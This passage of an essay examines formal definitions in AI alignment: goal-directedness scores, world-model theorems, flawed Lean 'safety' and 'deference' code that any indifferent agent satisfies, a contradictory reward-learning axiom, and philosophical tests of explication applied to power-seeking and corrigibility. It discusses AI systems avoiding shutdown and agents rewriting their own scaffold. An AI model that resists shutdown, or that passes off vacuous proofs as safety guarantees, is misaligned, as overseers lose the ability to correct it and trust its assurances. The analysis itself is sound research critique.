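Their example is a mouse with cheese on its left or right. The mouse scores log 2, or 0.69, if it always goes toward the cheese, and 0.19 if it does so 80 percent of the time. Similarly, the thermostat scores 0.69 for the goal of comfort if it always chooses correctly, and 0.19 if a loose wire makes it choose wrongly 20 percent of the time. Random actions score 0. A thermostat with its wires crossed, which always does the wrong thing, also scores 0.69, because its behavior is just as unlikely to be an accident.

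The score adds up over decisions. If each minute's action alone determines whether the room is comfortable, a thermostat scores about 998 in a day. A chess player who chooses among 30 moves 40 times can score at most 136. MacDermott and colleagues interpret the score as the amount of evidence that a system is pursuing a goal rather than behaving randomly, and a thermostat does provide a lot of evidence. But the comparison shows that the total doesn't measure how sophisticated or dangerous a system is.

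If nobody knows the system's goal, we can pick some variables and take the highest score over all utility functions of those variables. This avoids Shah's problem only if the variables exclude the system's own actions, because every deterministic policy is perfectly directed at doing what it does. Even then, the score depends on how finely the variables describe the outcome. A heater that is stuck on scores 0 if we record only whether the room is comfortable, but 0.69 if we record whether the room is freezing, comfortable or hot, because always turning on is the best policy for making the room as hot as possible.

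MacDermott and colleagues also prove a theorem about intermediate goals. If a system can affect a later result only through some earlier variables, it is at least as goal-directed toward those variables as toward the result. For example, if the thermostat affects a person's sleep only through the room's temperature, it scores at least as high for temperature as for sleep. People can therefore find evidence of long-term goals without waiting for the later results. But they need to run other policies in the same environment, which is hard with real systems.

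#### Where the definitions disagree

| | Agent or device? | Causal test | MEG toward comfort |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary thermostat | Probably a device | Fails | 0.69 |
| Heater stuck on | Probably a device | Fails | 0 |
| Thermostat that has learned the same rule | Probably a device | Passes | 0.69 |

The ordinary thermostat and the learning one behave identically until someone changes the heater, so definitions based only on normal behavior can't distinguish them. The causal test is probably the most relevant of the three to worries about shutdown because, unlike an ordinary thermostat, a system that adapts when its actions stop working might also find a way around an off switch.

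### Theorems that start from competence

Another approach is to assume that an agent succeeds at many tasks, which people can measure, and to derive what the agent must have learned. Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025), in *General agents contain world models*, prove a theorem of this kind under the following conditions:

- The environment has finitely many states and at least two actions, its probabilities don't change, and the agent can get from every state to every other.
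- The agent sees the full state, and its history and goal fix its next action.
- Goals are sequences of up to *n* steps, such as going to the kitchen and then turning on the dishwasher, or a choice between several sequences.
- For every such goal, the agent's chance of success is at least 1 − δ times the best possible chance.

Anyone who can give the agent goals and watch its actions can then estimate the probability *P* that an action in one state leads to another, with an error of at most

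$$\sqrt{\frac{2P(1-P)}{(n-1)(1-\delta)}}.$$

If *P* is 0.5, δ is 0.1 and *n* is 1,001, the estimate is within about 0.024 of the true value. Richens and colleagues call the full set of estimates a world model.

The proof gives the agent a choice between two bets. Suppose a door opens 70 percent of the time when a robot pushes it. The robot can press a left button and succeed if the door opens at most *r* times in ten pushes, or press a right button and succeed if it opens more than *r* times. When *r* is 6, the right button is better, with a 65 percent chance of success. When *r* is 7, the left button is better, with a 62 percent chance. The value of *r* at which an optimal robot switches buttons therefore shows that the door opens about seven times in ten. A less competent robot may switch at a slightly lower or higher *r*, which makes the estimate less exact.

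Long goals are essential, since Richens and colleagues also prove that nobody can recover any of the probabilities from an agent that is optimal only for goals about the very next state. Such an agent has to know which action is most likely to work, but not how likely, which is why a thermostat can do its job without a model of the house.

They tested the method on agents trained in a random environment with 20 states and 5 actions. The agents failed completely at some goals, which violates the theorem's conditions, but the estimates were still accurate when the agents did well on average.

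The theorem supports part of the usual picture of a capable agent. It shows that the agent's policy contains the information in the model, but not that the agent uses the model to plan. People supply the goals that the agent follows, so the theorem doesn't derive them. *Math for AI safety* says that a theory predicting an agent's effective utility function from its training would be an important advance, but no theorem of this kind provides one. The first condition excludes permanent shutdown, because an agent that is permanently off can't reach any other state.

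Several papers from 2026 relax the other conditions. In *What Capable Agents Must Know*, Nayebi (2026) requires good performance only on average and allows random actions. He proves that an agent that sees only part of its environment needs something like beliefs about the rest, stored in memory. He also compares some of what the agent must store to basic functions of emotion, though this comparison is an interpretation of the mathematics. *What Must Generalist Agents Remember?* (2026) studies agents that observe only their own history, so anything they know about their particular environment must be in their memory.

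*General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (Cifuentes, 2026) extends the theorem of Richens and colleagues to agents that act partly at random, provided δ is below one half. If δ were one half or more, the robot could choose a button by flipping a coin and succeed half of the time, and its choices would reveal nothing. Cifuentes also proves a version that needs far fewer goals, each with only two alternatives.

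His result holds even if every state looks the same to the agent, because the goals refer to the hidden states and an agent can achieve one without noticing. With no time limit, moving at random is the best way to carry out either bet. The agent only has to pick the more likely bet at the start, and to do that reliably, its policy must already reflect the hidden probabilities. Cifuentes notes that if the goals refer only to what the agent observes, an optimal agent no longer needs to know the underlying world.

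## How can a machine-checked theorem fail to say what its name says?

The faulty continuity axiom in *From Axioms to Algorithms* affects a theorem whose ordinary written version is not in doubt. The paper's section on AI contains Lean code under names such as `AlignedAIPreferences`, `safetyConstraint` and `safety_guarantee`. No well-known theorem supports these, so readers have to judge them by the code.

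The kernel ignores names and comments, so Lean will accept a definition called `safetyConstraint` whether it demands a great deal or nothing at all.

The problems below come from working through the printed code by hand, not from a published critique. No later version of the paper appears to correct them. The continuity axiom also applies to the AI code, where it would again leave only agents indifferent between all lotteries. To see what the other conditions do, suppose the axiom has been repaired.

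### A safety condition that every agent meets

In this code, an AI system has aligned preferences if they satisfy the von Neumann–Morgenstern axioms, a utility function represents them, and they meet two further conditions. One of these is about safety. Without the types, it reads:

```lean
safetyConstraint : ∀ p x, isCatastrophic x → p.val x > 0 → ∃ q, pref q p
```

In words, if a lottery *p* gives a catastrophic outcome *x* any chance, then the AI finds some lottery *q* at least as good as *p*. The comment above this line describes it as the AI avoiding catastrophic outcomes.

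But *q* can be *p* itself, because every lottery is at least as good as itself, which the paper proves from completeness in an earlier section. Every agent with complete preferences therefore meets the condition. For example, if an agent assigns a utility of 1 to war and 0 to peace, and *p* is certain war, then *q* can also be certain war.

The paper's appendix explains the condition as requiring "some other lottery" that the AI prefers. If the code required *q* to be different from *p*, an agent that likes war best would fail, because no other lottery is as good as certain war. An agent that likes two kinds of war equally would still pass, unless the code also required *q* to be strictly better than *p*.

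Even the strict version excludes only agents for which a catastrophe is among the best possible outcomes. Suppose an agent assigns utility 10 to a full warehouse of paperclips, 9 to a catastrophe and 0 to an empty warehouse. This agent satisfies the strict version because it prefers a full warehouse to any lottery that risks a catastrophe, but it would still choose the catastrophe over an empty warehouse.

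Requiring instead that every lottery with a risk of catastrophe be worse than every lottery without one is too strict for an agent that maximizes expected utility. Suppose a good result is worth 10, an acceptable one 9 and a catastrophe −1,000. A lottery with a 1 in 2,000 chance of catastrophe and otherwise a good result has an expected utility of about 9.5, so the agent prefers it to a guaranteed acceptable result. Making the catastrophe worse lowers the highest risk the agent will accept, but never to zero. The condition would therefore exclude every expected-utility maximizer that prefers one safe outcome to another.

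A useful condition has to be somewhere in between. It might limit how much risk the AI accepts for a given gain, though somebody would have to choose the limit. The paper claims that `safetyConstraint` establishes provable upper bounds on catastrophic outcomes, but that constraint contains no bound.

### Deference in reverse

The other condition is supposed to make the AI respect clear human preferences:

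```lean
deferencePrinciple : ∀ p q, (∀ r, humanPrefs p r → humanPrefs q r) → pref p q
```

Here `pref p q` means that the AI finds *p* at least as good as *q*. If `humanPrefs` takes its arguments in the same order, the part in parentheses means that whenever people find *p* at least as good as some lottery *r*, they also find *q* at least as good as *r*. When this holds, people find *q* at least as good as *p*, but the condition requires the AI to find *p* at least as good as *q*.

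Suppose there are two outcomes, a cure and an epidemic, and people prefer whichever lottery has the higher chance of a cure. Let *p* be the lottery that guarantees an epidemic and *q* the one that guarantees a cure. Every other lottery is better than *p*, so *p* is at least as good only as itself. Since *q* is also at least as good as *p*, the condition applies, and the AI has to rank the guaranteed epidemic at least as high as the guaranteed cure.

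The AI doesn't have to rank the cure at least as high as the epidemic. If we exchange *p* and *q*, the part in parentheses is false when *r* is the cure, because the cure is as good as itself but the epidemic isn't as good as the cure. So the AI can be indifferent between the two or prefer the epidemic, but it can't prefer the cure.

If `humanPrefs` takes its arguments in the opposite order, the same line is correct. The part in parentheses then means that any lottery people find at least as good as *p*, they also find at least as good as *q*. Since *p* is at least as good as itself, people find *p* at least as good as *q*, and the AI must too.

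The printed code doesn't specify the order. The appendix says in English that the AI should prefer *p* to *q* if people prefer *p* to *r* whenever they prefer *q* to *r*. This is a sensible principle, but a direct translation into Lean would have `humanPrefs q r` before the arrow and `humanPrefs p r` after it. The most likely explanation is that two letters are in the wrong places.

The condition has another problem that doesn't depend on the order. If people haven't expressed any preferences yet, `humanPrefs` is false for every pair. An "if" statement with a false first part counts as true, so the part in parentheses is true for every *p* and *q*. The AI must then rank every lottery at least as high as every other, and so be indifferent between all of them. Someone who wrote "respects clear human preferences" probably wanted the AI to be free to rank the lotteries in any order when people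 haven't expressed a preference.

Swapping the two letters wouldn't make the condition demanding either, because it only requires the AI to rank one lottery "at least as high" as another. An agent that is indifferent between everything meets this condition and the safety condition. Under the paper's original continuity axiom, no other kind of agent qualifies. So as printed, an AI system has aligned preferences exactly when it doesn't care what happens, whatever people want.

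### An axiom that proves everything

The next part of the code is about reward learning, in which developers collect human judgments about which of two things is better and fit a reward function to them. The code represents the data as a list of pairs, where (*p*, *q*) means that somebody preferred *p* to *q*. A reward model consists of a utility function and a preference relation. An axiom called `reward_learning_vnm_compliant` then asserts that the model's preferences are complete and transitive under three conditions:

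- The list contains at least one pair.
- The list never contains both a pair and its reverse.
- The model agrees with every pair on the list.

The code intends the preference relation to come from the utility function, with *p* at least as good as *q* if its expected utility is at least as high. But it makes this only the default. In Lean, anyone who creates an object can replace a default value with another one. A much smaller example shows why that matters here:

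```lean
structure Box where
  n : Nat
  double : Nat := 2 * n

axiom double_ok (b : Box) : b.double = 2 * b.n

theorem anything (P : Prop) : P :=
  absurd (double_ok { n := 3, double := 7 }) (by decide)
```

A box contains a number `n` and a second number, which is twice `n` unless somebody enters a different value. The axiom is that the second number is always twice the first. But a box can also contain 3 and 7, so the axiom implies that 7 equals 6. The last two lines use this contradiction to prove an arbitrary statement `P`, since anything follows from a contradiction.

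The reward-learning axiom has the same flaw. Let *p* be a guaranteed cure and *q* a guaranteed epidemic, and let the list contain only the pair (*p*, *q*). For any utility function, we can replace the default preference relation with one that holds only for (*p*, *q*).

1. The list contains one pair, so it isn't empty.
2. It doesn't contain (*q*, *p*), because *p* and *q* are different.
3. The model agrees with the only pair on the list.
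4. By the axiom, the model's preferences are therefore complete, so *p* is at least as good as *p*.
5. But the relation doesn't hold for (*p*, *p*), which is a contradiction.

Anyone using this axiom can therefore prove that 0 equals 1, or that every AI system is aligned, and the kernel will accept the proof.

The paper's main text claims to prove that learned reward models have complete and transitive preferences, and it names the two theorems, but neither is in the printed code. The appendix contradicts this and correctly calls the statement an axiom, assumed without proof. It also says that the test for whether the data cover enough cases is simplified, since one pair is enough to pass.

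Always calculating the preference relation from the utility function easily removes the contradiction. The axiom then becomes a simple theorem, because any two numbers can be compared and "at least as high" is transitive. But the proof no longer uses the three conditions, so even an untrained model with random utilities has complete and transitive preferences.

The condition that the model agree with the data is also weak. A model that assigns utility 0 to every outcome makes all lotteries equally good, so *p* is always "at least as good" as *q*, and the model agrees with every possible list. The repaired theorem would be true, but developers couldn't use it to tell whether their model had learned what people want.

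### Guarantees that the user supplies

The paper also defines a safe policy for reinforcement learning, which comes with a safety value for every action in every state and a minimum acceptable value. The theorem `safety_guarantee` states that the policy never takes an action whose safety value is below the minimum.

The main text calls this a theorem, but in the code it is a requirement. Whoever creates a policy of this type has to supply the proof. That is a reasonable way to write a specification, but the same person also chooses the safety values. A drone operator could make every policy pass by assigning a safety value of 1 to every action, including flying into a crowd, and setting the minimum to 0.

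According to its title, this part of the paper bounds regret, which is how much an agent loses, compared with the best policy, while it is still learning. But the printed code doesn't define regret. Its only lemma shows, according to its comment, that safe policies preserve the von Neumann–Morgenstern axioms. The proof just returns another requirement that the policy's creator had to meet. That requirement compares expected utilities, and any utility function would satisfy it, whether or not the policy is safe.

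The last example is supposed to calculate utilities for four stocks from somebody's preferences. The preferences are a placeholder that treats every lottery as at least as good as every other. The function that should construct the utilities is also a placeholder and returns 0 for every outcome. A comment nevertheless lists outputs of 0.85 for Apple and 0.72 for Microsoft. The command that would run the calculation is commented out, so Lean never executes it.

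In this case 0 is the correct answer, because someone who says "yes" to every comparison is indifferent between all the stocks. The code comments label both functions as placeholders, but the main text describes the result as certified from the raw preference data to the final utilities.

The stock example also adds an axiom that the placeholder's preferences satisfy the von Neumann–Morgenstern axioms. This addition is harmless because it happens to be true and a short proof could replace it.

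### The main theorem

The contradictory axiom doesn't affect the proof of the von Neumann–Morgenstern theorem, because the proof in the appendix doesn't use anything from the AI section.

But the appendix follows only part of the Lean code for the theorem. It covers the construction of the utility function and some of its basic properties, such as the fact that each outcome is as good as its matching mixture of the best and worst ones. It outlines the remaining steps in ordinary prose, including the theorem's conclusion that the agent prefers whichever lottery has the higher expected utility. Readers who want to confirm that Lean checked the whole proof have to go to the paper's code repository.

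### What each check can find

Running `#print axioms` on a theorem that depends on `reward_learning_vnm_compliant` would list that axiom by name, along with any of Lean's standard axioms the theorem uses. The reader would know to look at it, but Lean wouldn't report that it is contradictory. The command also doesn't list assumptions that are part of a definition or a theorem's statement, such as the continuity axiom and the safety condition, so a theorem with a short list of axioms may still assume a lot.

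Writing an assumption into the statement of a theorem is usually safer than declaring it as an axiom. If the assumption is contradictory, the theorem is vacuous, but nobody can use the contradiction to prove other theorems. Everyone who reads the statement can also see the assumption.

Searching for `sorry` doesn't find placeholders like a function that returns 0 for every outcome, because Lean accepts that function as a complete definition even though it doesn't compute what its name describes.

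Examples are a better test of definitions. For each definition, someone can try to prove in Lean that a case that should satisfy it does, and that a case that should violate it does. An attempt to prove that the war-loving agent violates `safetyConstraint` would fail, and the reason would soon be obvious. The cure and the epidemic test `deferencePrinciple` in the same way.

This kind of test would also have exposed the flaw in the continuity axiom. The paper reports checking that preferences based on a utility function satisfy all its axioms, but the printed code proves this only for independence. An attempt to prove continuity for the paper's example of a traveler who prefers Paris to a remote village would have failed.

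An earlier formalization of the same theorem includes a test of this kind in its main result. *Von-Neumann-Morgenstern Utility Theorem* (Parsert and Kaliszyk, 2018), which uses another proof assistant, Isabelle, presents the axioms as both necessary and sufficient for an expected utility function to exist. "Necessary" means that every agent that maximizes expected utility satisfies the axioms. With the faulty version of continuity, that half of the theorem would be false, so nobody could prove it.

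| Problem | `#print axioms` | Searching for `sorry` | Testing examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Contradictory axiom about reward models | Lists it for theorems that use it | Finds nothing | Finds it with a model that has unusual preferences |
| Safety condition that every agent meets | Finds nothing | Finds nothing | Finds it with an agent that likes war |
| Deference in reverse | Finds nothing | Finds nothing | Finds it with one good and one bad outcome |
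| Continuity that only indifferent agents satisfy | Finds nothing | Finds nothing | Finds it with the traveler |
| Placeholder that returns 0 | Finds nothing | Finds nothing | Finds it with any real preference |

Somebody still has to read every definition, if only to think of good examples, but reading alone can miss a lot. The continuity axiom looks like a careful version of the textbook one, and the mistake appears only when the middle lottery is exactly as good as the best or the worst one. Reversed arguments are also hard to spot, because readers tend to see what the comment describes.

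### Disclosing what Lean checked

Two papers from September 2026 separate their machine-checked results from their assumptions much more clearly.

*Doctrine as a Fixed Point* (Bauer, 2026) studies a legal question about human oversight. The EU's AI Act requires that people be able to override high-risk AI systems, but customers can't easily see whether a company's staff still have the skills to do so. A company could show confidence by promising a large payment if its service fails. But courts might refuse to enforce a payment far above the customer's actual loss, and the promise would then prove little.

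In Bauer's model, courts enforce larger payments only if the market already rewards companies for keeping human backup. That in turn depends on how much people expect courts to enforce. If people expect a multiple *m* of the actual loss, courts will enforce

$$D(m) = 1 + \bar{\lambda}\,F(m),$$

where *F*(*m*) is the share of cases in which a promise of *m* times the loss is enough to identify the companies with real backup, and λ̄ is the most that courts would ever add. Suppose λ̄ is 3 and every case needs a multiple of 2. If people expect less than 2, courts enforce only the loss itself, a multiple of 1. If people expect 2 or more, courts enforce 4. Both 1 and 4 are fixed points, meaning that courts do what people expect. If a crisis pushes expectations from 4 to below 2, they fall to 1 and stay there.

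Lean checked the part of this argument that relies only on order, including the existence of a fixed point and the result that such a fall doesn't reverse itself. Bauer reports that these proofs use no axioms, not even Lean's standard three. The paper also lists the results that nobody formalized, including the condition for having more than one fixed point, the formulas for tipping points, and the expected recovery times when expectations also change at random.

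Bauer adds that the model's numbers are calibrated from legal sources, not estimated from data, and that no court is known to have recognized this interest in human backup. The model's dividing line for England, a multiple of 1.77, therefore depends on much more than the Lean proof.

Bobadilla-Suarez, Suh and Fortin (2026), in *Audit the Scaffold, Not the Checkpoint*, ask whether an AI coding agent can keep improving its work if nobody retrains the model. They focus on the scaffold, the tools, tests and prompts around the model, which the agent may be able to rewrite. They measure the quality of a draft on a scale from 0 to 1. If round *t* of revision raises the expected quality by at least η*ₜ*, then

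$$\sum_{t=1}^{\infty} \eta_t \;\le\; 1 - V(z_0),$$

where *V*(*z*₀) is the quality of the first draft. An agent that starts at 0.4 can gain at most 0.6 in total, so its gains must shrink toward zero.

The paper reports that Lean checked the algebra with "no axiom, no sorry", and it lists two assumptions that Lean couldn't check. The first is that rewriting the scaffold can extend the set of changes the agent can reach. The second is that every frozen model has a quality ceiling that no scaffold can exceed. The paper concludes that an agent with a frozen model levels off at or below this ceiling, which is close to the second assumption. Because the paper labels that assumption, a reader can see how little the proof adds to it.

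Lean was more useful elsewhere in the paper. Bobadilla-Suarez and colleagues had conjectured that picking the best answer from several agents could beat the best single agent, but the formalization produced a counterexample in which two agents reach different answers of equal value. It also showed that their result about consulting all the agents in every round relies on an extra assumption.

They prove that a majority vote gets every task right exactly when fewer than half of the agents fail each task. They call this result bookkeeping, and it holds for any group of agents, but whether a real group meets the condition has to be measured. In their tests with 30 agents from one model family, a majority of the agents failed on each of 23 tasks out of 55.

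Even this paper has a result that is vacuous as printed. The other half of its central claim about when improvement levels off is that if expected quality rises by at least some fixed amount *c* every round, it grows without bound. But the paper's quality scale stops at 1, so no agent can meet this condition. With *c* at 0.01, for example, an agent that starts at 0 would have to exceed the maximum after 101 rounds. Removing the upper limit for this half would fix the statement, and the paper acknowledges that an open-ended objective might have no maximum. The paper reports that Lean verified both halves, which is possible because a vacuous statement is still true.

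## How can one tell whether a formal definition keeps the informal idea?

Testing a definition on examples works only if people know the right answers. An agent that likes war best should clearly fail a safety condition, so the mistake in `safetyConstraint` is easy to confirm. It is harder to say whether an agent locked in a room away from its off switch is corrigible. Philosophers and logicians have had the same difficulty with other vague words, but they have largely overcome it for "computable" and "valid".

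### Replacing a vague concept

The philosopher Rudolf Carnap used the term "explication" for replacing a vague concept with a more exact one. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Supplement to Rudolf Carnap* lists four things he wanted from the replacement:

- **Similarity:** it can do the old concept's job in the uses that matter.
- **Exactness:** it has explicit rules, within a clear system of concepts.
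- **Fruitfulness:** it helps people state general laws or prove theorems.
- **Simplicity:** it is as simple as the other three allow.

Each of these comes in degrees, and Carnap allowed the formal concept to differ greatly from the informal one. People used to count whales as fish. Biologists adopted a concept of fish that excludes whales because it was more useful for research, so agreement with ordinary usage can't be the only test.

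Sometimes an informal word needs two formal definitions because it has two meanings. Suppose a blood test raises the probability that a patient has a rare disease from 0.1 percent to 5 percent. The result confirms the disease if "confirm" means "make more probable", but not if it means "make probable". Scientists use the word both ways. The philosopher Carl Hempel showed that some plausible principles about confirmation together imply that every hypothesis confirms every other. Carnap explained this by proposing that some of the principles are about one meaning and some are about the other. He admitted to mixing up the two meanings in parts of the first edition of his book on probability.

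On this approach, one replacement for a vague concept can be better than another for a given purpose, but none is the single correct one. An engineer designing an off switch needs a property that makes the switch work, whatever people call it, while someone checking whether Bostrom was right about power needs a definition that matches what he meant.

### Strawson's objection

In 1963, the philosopher P. F. Strawson objected that explication changes the subject. He wrote that giving a scientific definition to someone with a philosophical question is like giving a physiology textbook to someone who sighs that they wish they understood the human heart.

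*On Strawson's Critique of Explication as a Method in Philosophy* (Pinder, 2018) reconstructs the argument behind this remark. Suppose a plate feels warm to Jessica and cold to Luke. Neither seems mistaken, but nothing can be both warm and cold, so the plate seems to be neither. If we replace "warm" with "has a high temperature", the puzzle disappears, because a thermometer reading doesn't depend on how the plate feels to anyone. But we still don't know which step of the original argument was wrong, or why it looked right.

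Carnap replied that ordinary language is like a pocketknife, which is useful for many jobs but too crude for some. He argued that a bacteriologist who uses a microtome, a machine for cutting very thin slices, isn't evading the problem of how to use a pocketknife. The philosopher Patrick Maher pointed out that this comparison fails if the original question was about ordinary language itself.

Maher's better reply was to keep both concepts. In this method, we prove something about the exact concept, translate the proof back into ordinary words and check whether each step still seems right. Pinder thinks this can work, and notes that Strawson objected to discarding the old concept, which Maher's method keeps.

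Translating the proof of the power-seeking theorems into ordinary words shows where it falls short of the informal argument. The proof pairs every goal that would lead an AI system to accept shutdown with another that would lead it to avoid shutdown. This sounds right, at least for environments like those in the theorems. But the informal argument also needs the second goal to be about as likely as the first, and no step in the proof shows that.

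Strawson had a milder criticism of definitions that stay close to the ordinary concept. He thought they could help, but that most of the clarification comes from explaining how the formal concept relates to the ordinary one. His point fits the dispute between Turner and Thorstad, who agree about the theorems but disagree about how to connect them to real AI systems.

### Why logicians accept the definition of computability

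Long before electronic computers, mathematicians had an informal idea of a mechanical method. It is a finite list of exact instructions that a person could follow with pencil and paper, without insight, to get the result in finitely many steps. In 1936, Alonzo Church and Alan Turing each proposed an exact definition of what such methods can compute. One version of Church's definition repeatedly substituted symbols in formulas, and Turing's used a simple machine that reads and writes symbols on a tape.

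The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Church-Turing Thesis* (1997) explains why logicians now accept that these definitions capture the informal idea. The definitions look very different, but they all pick out the same functions, as does every later attempt at an exact definition. Also, whenever someone has checked a function that people know how to compute mechanically, it has turned out to be computable by a Turing machine.

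This is strong evidence, but it has weaknesses. The logician Georg Kreisel asked what rules out a systematic error, since equivalent definitions can all be wrong. The lack of a counterexample can also mislead. The primitive recursive functions are roughly those that a program can compute using only loops whose length is fixed before they start. They include addition, multiplication, powers and most other functions that people use, so in the 1920s one might have hoped that they were all the mechanically computable functions. In 1928, Wilhelm Ackermann described a function that a person can compute by following rules but that isn't primitive recursive.

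Turing also argued more directly, starting from a human clerk doing calculations and listing what seemed essential. The clerk can distinguish only finitely many symbols, can look at only a limited number of squares of paper at once, and has only finitely many relevant states of mind. Turing then showed that one of his machines can do whatever such a clerk can. Kurt Gödel had called Church's proposal "thoroughly unsatisfactory" and seems to have accepted the thesis only after seeing Turing's version.

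Someone can still dispute the list, as Gödel later did. He thought Turing had ignored that the mind keeps developing, and that the number of its states might therefore have no limit. A proof that starts from axioms about computation convinces only people who accept those axioms. But it is much easier to judge whether a clerk can look at an unlimited number of squares of paper at once than whether a technical definition in logic matches the word "computable".

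The logician Emil Post objected when Church presented the match between the two concepts as a definition. He considered it a working hypothesis and thought calling it a definition "blinds us to the need of its continual verification".

### Squeezing arguments

Kreisel distinguished formal rigor from informal rigor. Formal rigor means checking that a derivation follows given rules, which a proof assistant does. He described informal rigor as analyzing intuitive notions as precisely as possible to find the right rules and definitions (quoted in Dean and Kurokawa, 2021, *On the methodology of informal rigour*). His best-known example of informal rigor comes close to proving that a definition is adequate.

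*Squeezing arguments* (Smith 2010) gives a clear version of it, about what makes an argument valid because of its form. Informally, an argument is valid in this sense if its premises can't be true while its conclusion is false, whatever things the world contains and whatever the argument's names and descriptions refer to. For example, "everyone admires someone, so someone is admired by everyone" isn't valid. If we make it about numbers and replace "admires" with "is smaller than", the premise is true because every number is smaller than some other number, but the conclusion is false because no number is larger than all numbers.

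The squeezing argument places this informal idea between two exact ones. It applies to arguments in first-order logic, the standard logic of "and", "not", "every" and "some".

1. If an argument has a proof in a standard proof system, it is valid in the informal sense, because each rule of the system leads only from truths to truths.
2. If an argument is valid in the informal sense, it has no counterexample in the natural numbers, because any such counterexample would make the premises true and the conclusion false.
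3. If an argument has no counterexample in the natural numbers, it has a proof. This is a mathematical theorem, which follows from the usual proof of Gödel's completeness theorem.

Let *S* be the set of arguments that have a proof, *I* the set of informally valid ones and *N* the set of those without a counterexample in the natural numbers. The three steps then give

$$S \subseteq I \subseteq N \subseteq S,$$

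so all three sets are the same. The informal idea was vague about what "things" the world could contain, but the vagueness makes no difference to which arguments are valid.

Lean could check the third step but not the first two, because those mention the informal idea. Chow (2016), in *Counterfactuals in relative computability theory*, likewise says that in squeezing arguments generally, the step connecting the informal concept to the exact ones isn't mathematical. The argument reduces a hard question about adequacy to two questions whose answers hardly anyone disputes.

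Smith adds that the informal idea in the squeezing argument is already fairly refined. Before any theory, people may be unsure whether "the cup contains water, so it contains H₂O" is valid, or whether a contradiction implies everything. Someone has to settle such questions first, and could reasonably settle them differently. The argument shows only that once someone has settled them in one particular way, nothing else is left to decide.

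Such arguments are rare even in logic. In *Squeezing Church's Thesis Again*, Smith claims that a similar argument can informally prove Church's thesis about computability, though he acknowledges this is a minority view. *In Defense of the Unprovability of the Church-Turing Thesis*, by Bringsjord and Sundar G., raises three objections to his proof and rejects it.

### Tests for a definition

Few alignment concepts are likely to allow a squeezing argument, but these cases suggest some practical tests:

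1. Before choosing a definition, write down what should follow from it and which cases it has to get right.
2. Prove each of these consequences as a small lemma.
3. Look for cases where the definition and people's judgment disagree.
4. Compare the definition with its rivals, by proving them equivalent or finding a case that separates them.

Wentworth gives an example from computer security in *Why Agent Foundations*. Engineers want a device whose radio emissions reveal nothing about its internal signals. They might define "reveals nothing" as zero correlation between the two, but a clever adversary could still learn something.

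Suppose the secret is −1, 0 or 1 with equal probability, and the device leaks the square of the secret. The correlation between the secret and the leak is zero, because the cases −1 and 1 cancel out. Without the leak, an observer guesses the secret correctly a third of the time. A leaked 0 reveals the secret and a leaked 1 leaves two possibilities, so seeing the leak raises the chance of a correct guess to two thirds.

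A better definition is zero mutual information, which means that the probabilities of the possible secrets are the same after seeing the leaked signal as before. So no way of using the signal can improve anyone's guesses, which is what the engineers wanted. Correlation fails the first two tests, and the squared secret is the kind of case the third test is meant to find.

Wentworth uses "True Name" for a mathematical formulation of an idea that keeps working as intended even when something optimizes hard against it. He thinks alignment needs such definitions for concepts like goals and optimization, because a powerful AI system would find the cases where a rough substitute fails. His "acid test" is to show, by both proof and experiment, that whatever meets the definition also has the other properties people expect of the concept.

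A commenter objected that nobody can confirm that the mutual information is exactly zero. Even two independent coins can land the same way three times in a row and look connected. The reply in the comments on *Why Agent Foundations* is that small errors are harmless if they stay small everywhere. Suppose a scoring rule rates every plan within 1 point of its true value. The highest-scoring plan may be overrated by 1 point and the best plan underrated by 1, so choosing by score loses at most 2 points. The argument is correct, but it requires the rule to be nearly right about every plan, including strange ones that only a very capable system would think of.

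### Power, corrigibility and goal-directedness

We can try a squeezing argument on "position A gives an agent more power than position B". If A offers everything that B offers and more, then A gives more power. If B offers everything that A offers, then A doesn't give more power. But many pairs, such as the traveler's two tickets, one for ruling out a city and one for picking a favorite, meet neither condition. No theorem closes the gap between the two conditions, and Tarsney's proof that no ranking of all positions can predict what random agents choose suggests that a cleverer definition wouldn't help much.

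The rival definitions of power therefore agree when A offers everything that B does. POWER also counts A as at least as good in that case, because more options never hurt. The definitions disagree when each position has something the other lacks, which is true of most real choices. Writing down the required consequences would also have revealed a problem early on. One required consequence is surely that an agent that takes control away from people leaves them with less power, which a model with only one agent can't express.

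Soares and colleagues wrote down their requirements for corrigibility before looking for a solution, so they could see exactly where utility indifference failed. Later definitions meet different parts of that list, and the example of the agent locked away from its off switch shows that they aren't equivalent. It may make sense to split corrigibility into what an agent tries to do and what people can make it do, much as Carnap split the concept of confirmation. Anyone who uses a theorem about one as evidence for the other then needs a further premise, such as Nayebi's assumption of a vigilant human.

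Goal-directedness is the worst case, because its definitions disagree even about whether a thermostat has it. Wentworth describes a further disagreement he found in an interview on the AI safety podcast AXRP, *Natural Abstractions with John Wentworth* (2022). People had told him that a system that trades must be maximizing expected utility if it can't be money-pumped, meaning that nobody can extract free money from it, so he tried to find the utility function of a financial market. Economists had already proved that even an ideal market, which can't be money-pumped, generally doesn't have one.

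Suppose, for example, that two traders, Ann and Bob, swap one joint deal for another only if neither of them loses by it. One deal is worth 5 to Ann and 3 to Bob, and another is worth 4 to Ann and 6 to Bob. They won't swap the first for the second, because Ann would lose, or the second for the first, because Bob would. A single utility function for the pair would therefore have to assign the two deals equal value. If the second deal were then worth 7 to Bob, it would have to be better than the first, but Ann would still refuse the swap. Nobody can pump money out of the pair, since every swap they accept leaves both at least as well off.

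"Can't be exploited" and "maximizes a utility function" are both attractive ways to make "rational agent" precise, but a market can meet the first definition without meeting the second. Proposed definitions of goal-directedness keep turning out to differ like this, whereas those of computability kept turning out to be equivalent. This is a reason not to rely on theorems that use only one of the definitions, though it doesn't show that the concept is hopeless.

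### Formalizing too early

Some alignment researchers worry about premature formalization. People trained in mathematics may find vague arguments uncomfortable and quickly write down a definition so they can start proving things. They then study the definition without checking whether it still matches the idea that made it interesting. A commenter on *Why Agent Foundations* doubted that the "agents", "actions" and "rewards" of Markov decision processes are True Names, but noted that researchers who extend these models don't seem to prioritize finding better definitions, and asked why alignment should be different. Wentworth's point about systems that optimize hard against a definition is one possible answer.

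Some concepts may have no exact version worth finding. Kreisel was optimistic. He observed that people who examine a traditional concept usually find unexpected ambiguities and conclude that nothing lies behind it, although in many cases a few distinctions were enough to get decisive results. But his successes came from logic. An idea like manipulation depends on facts about people and may have as many borderline cases as "tall".

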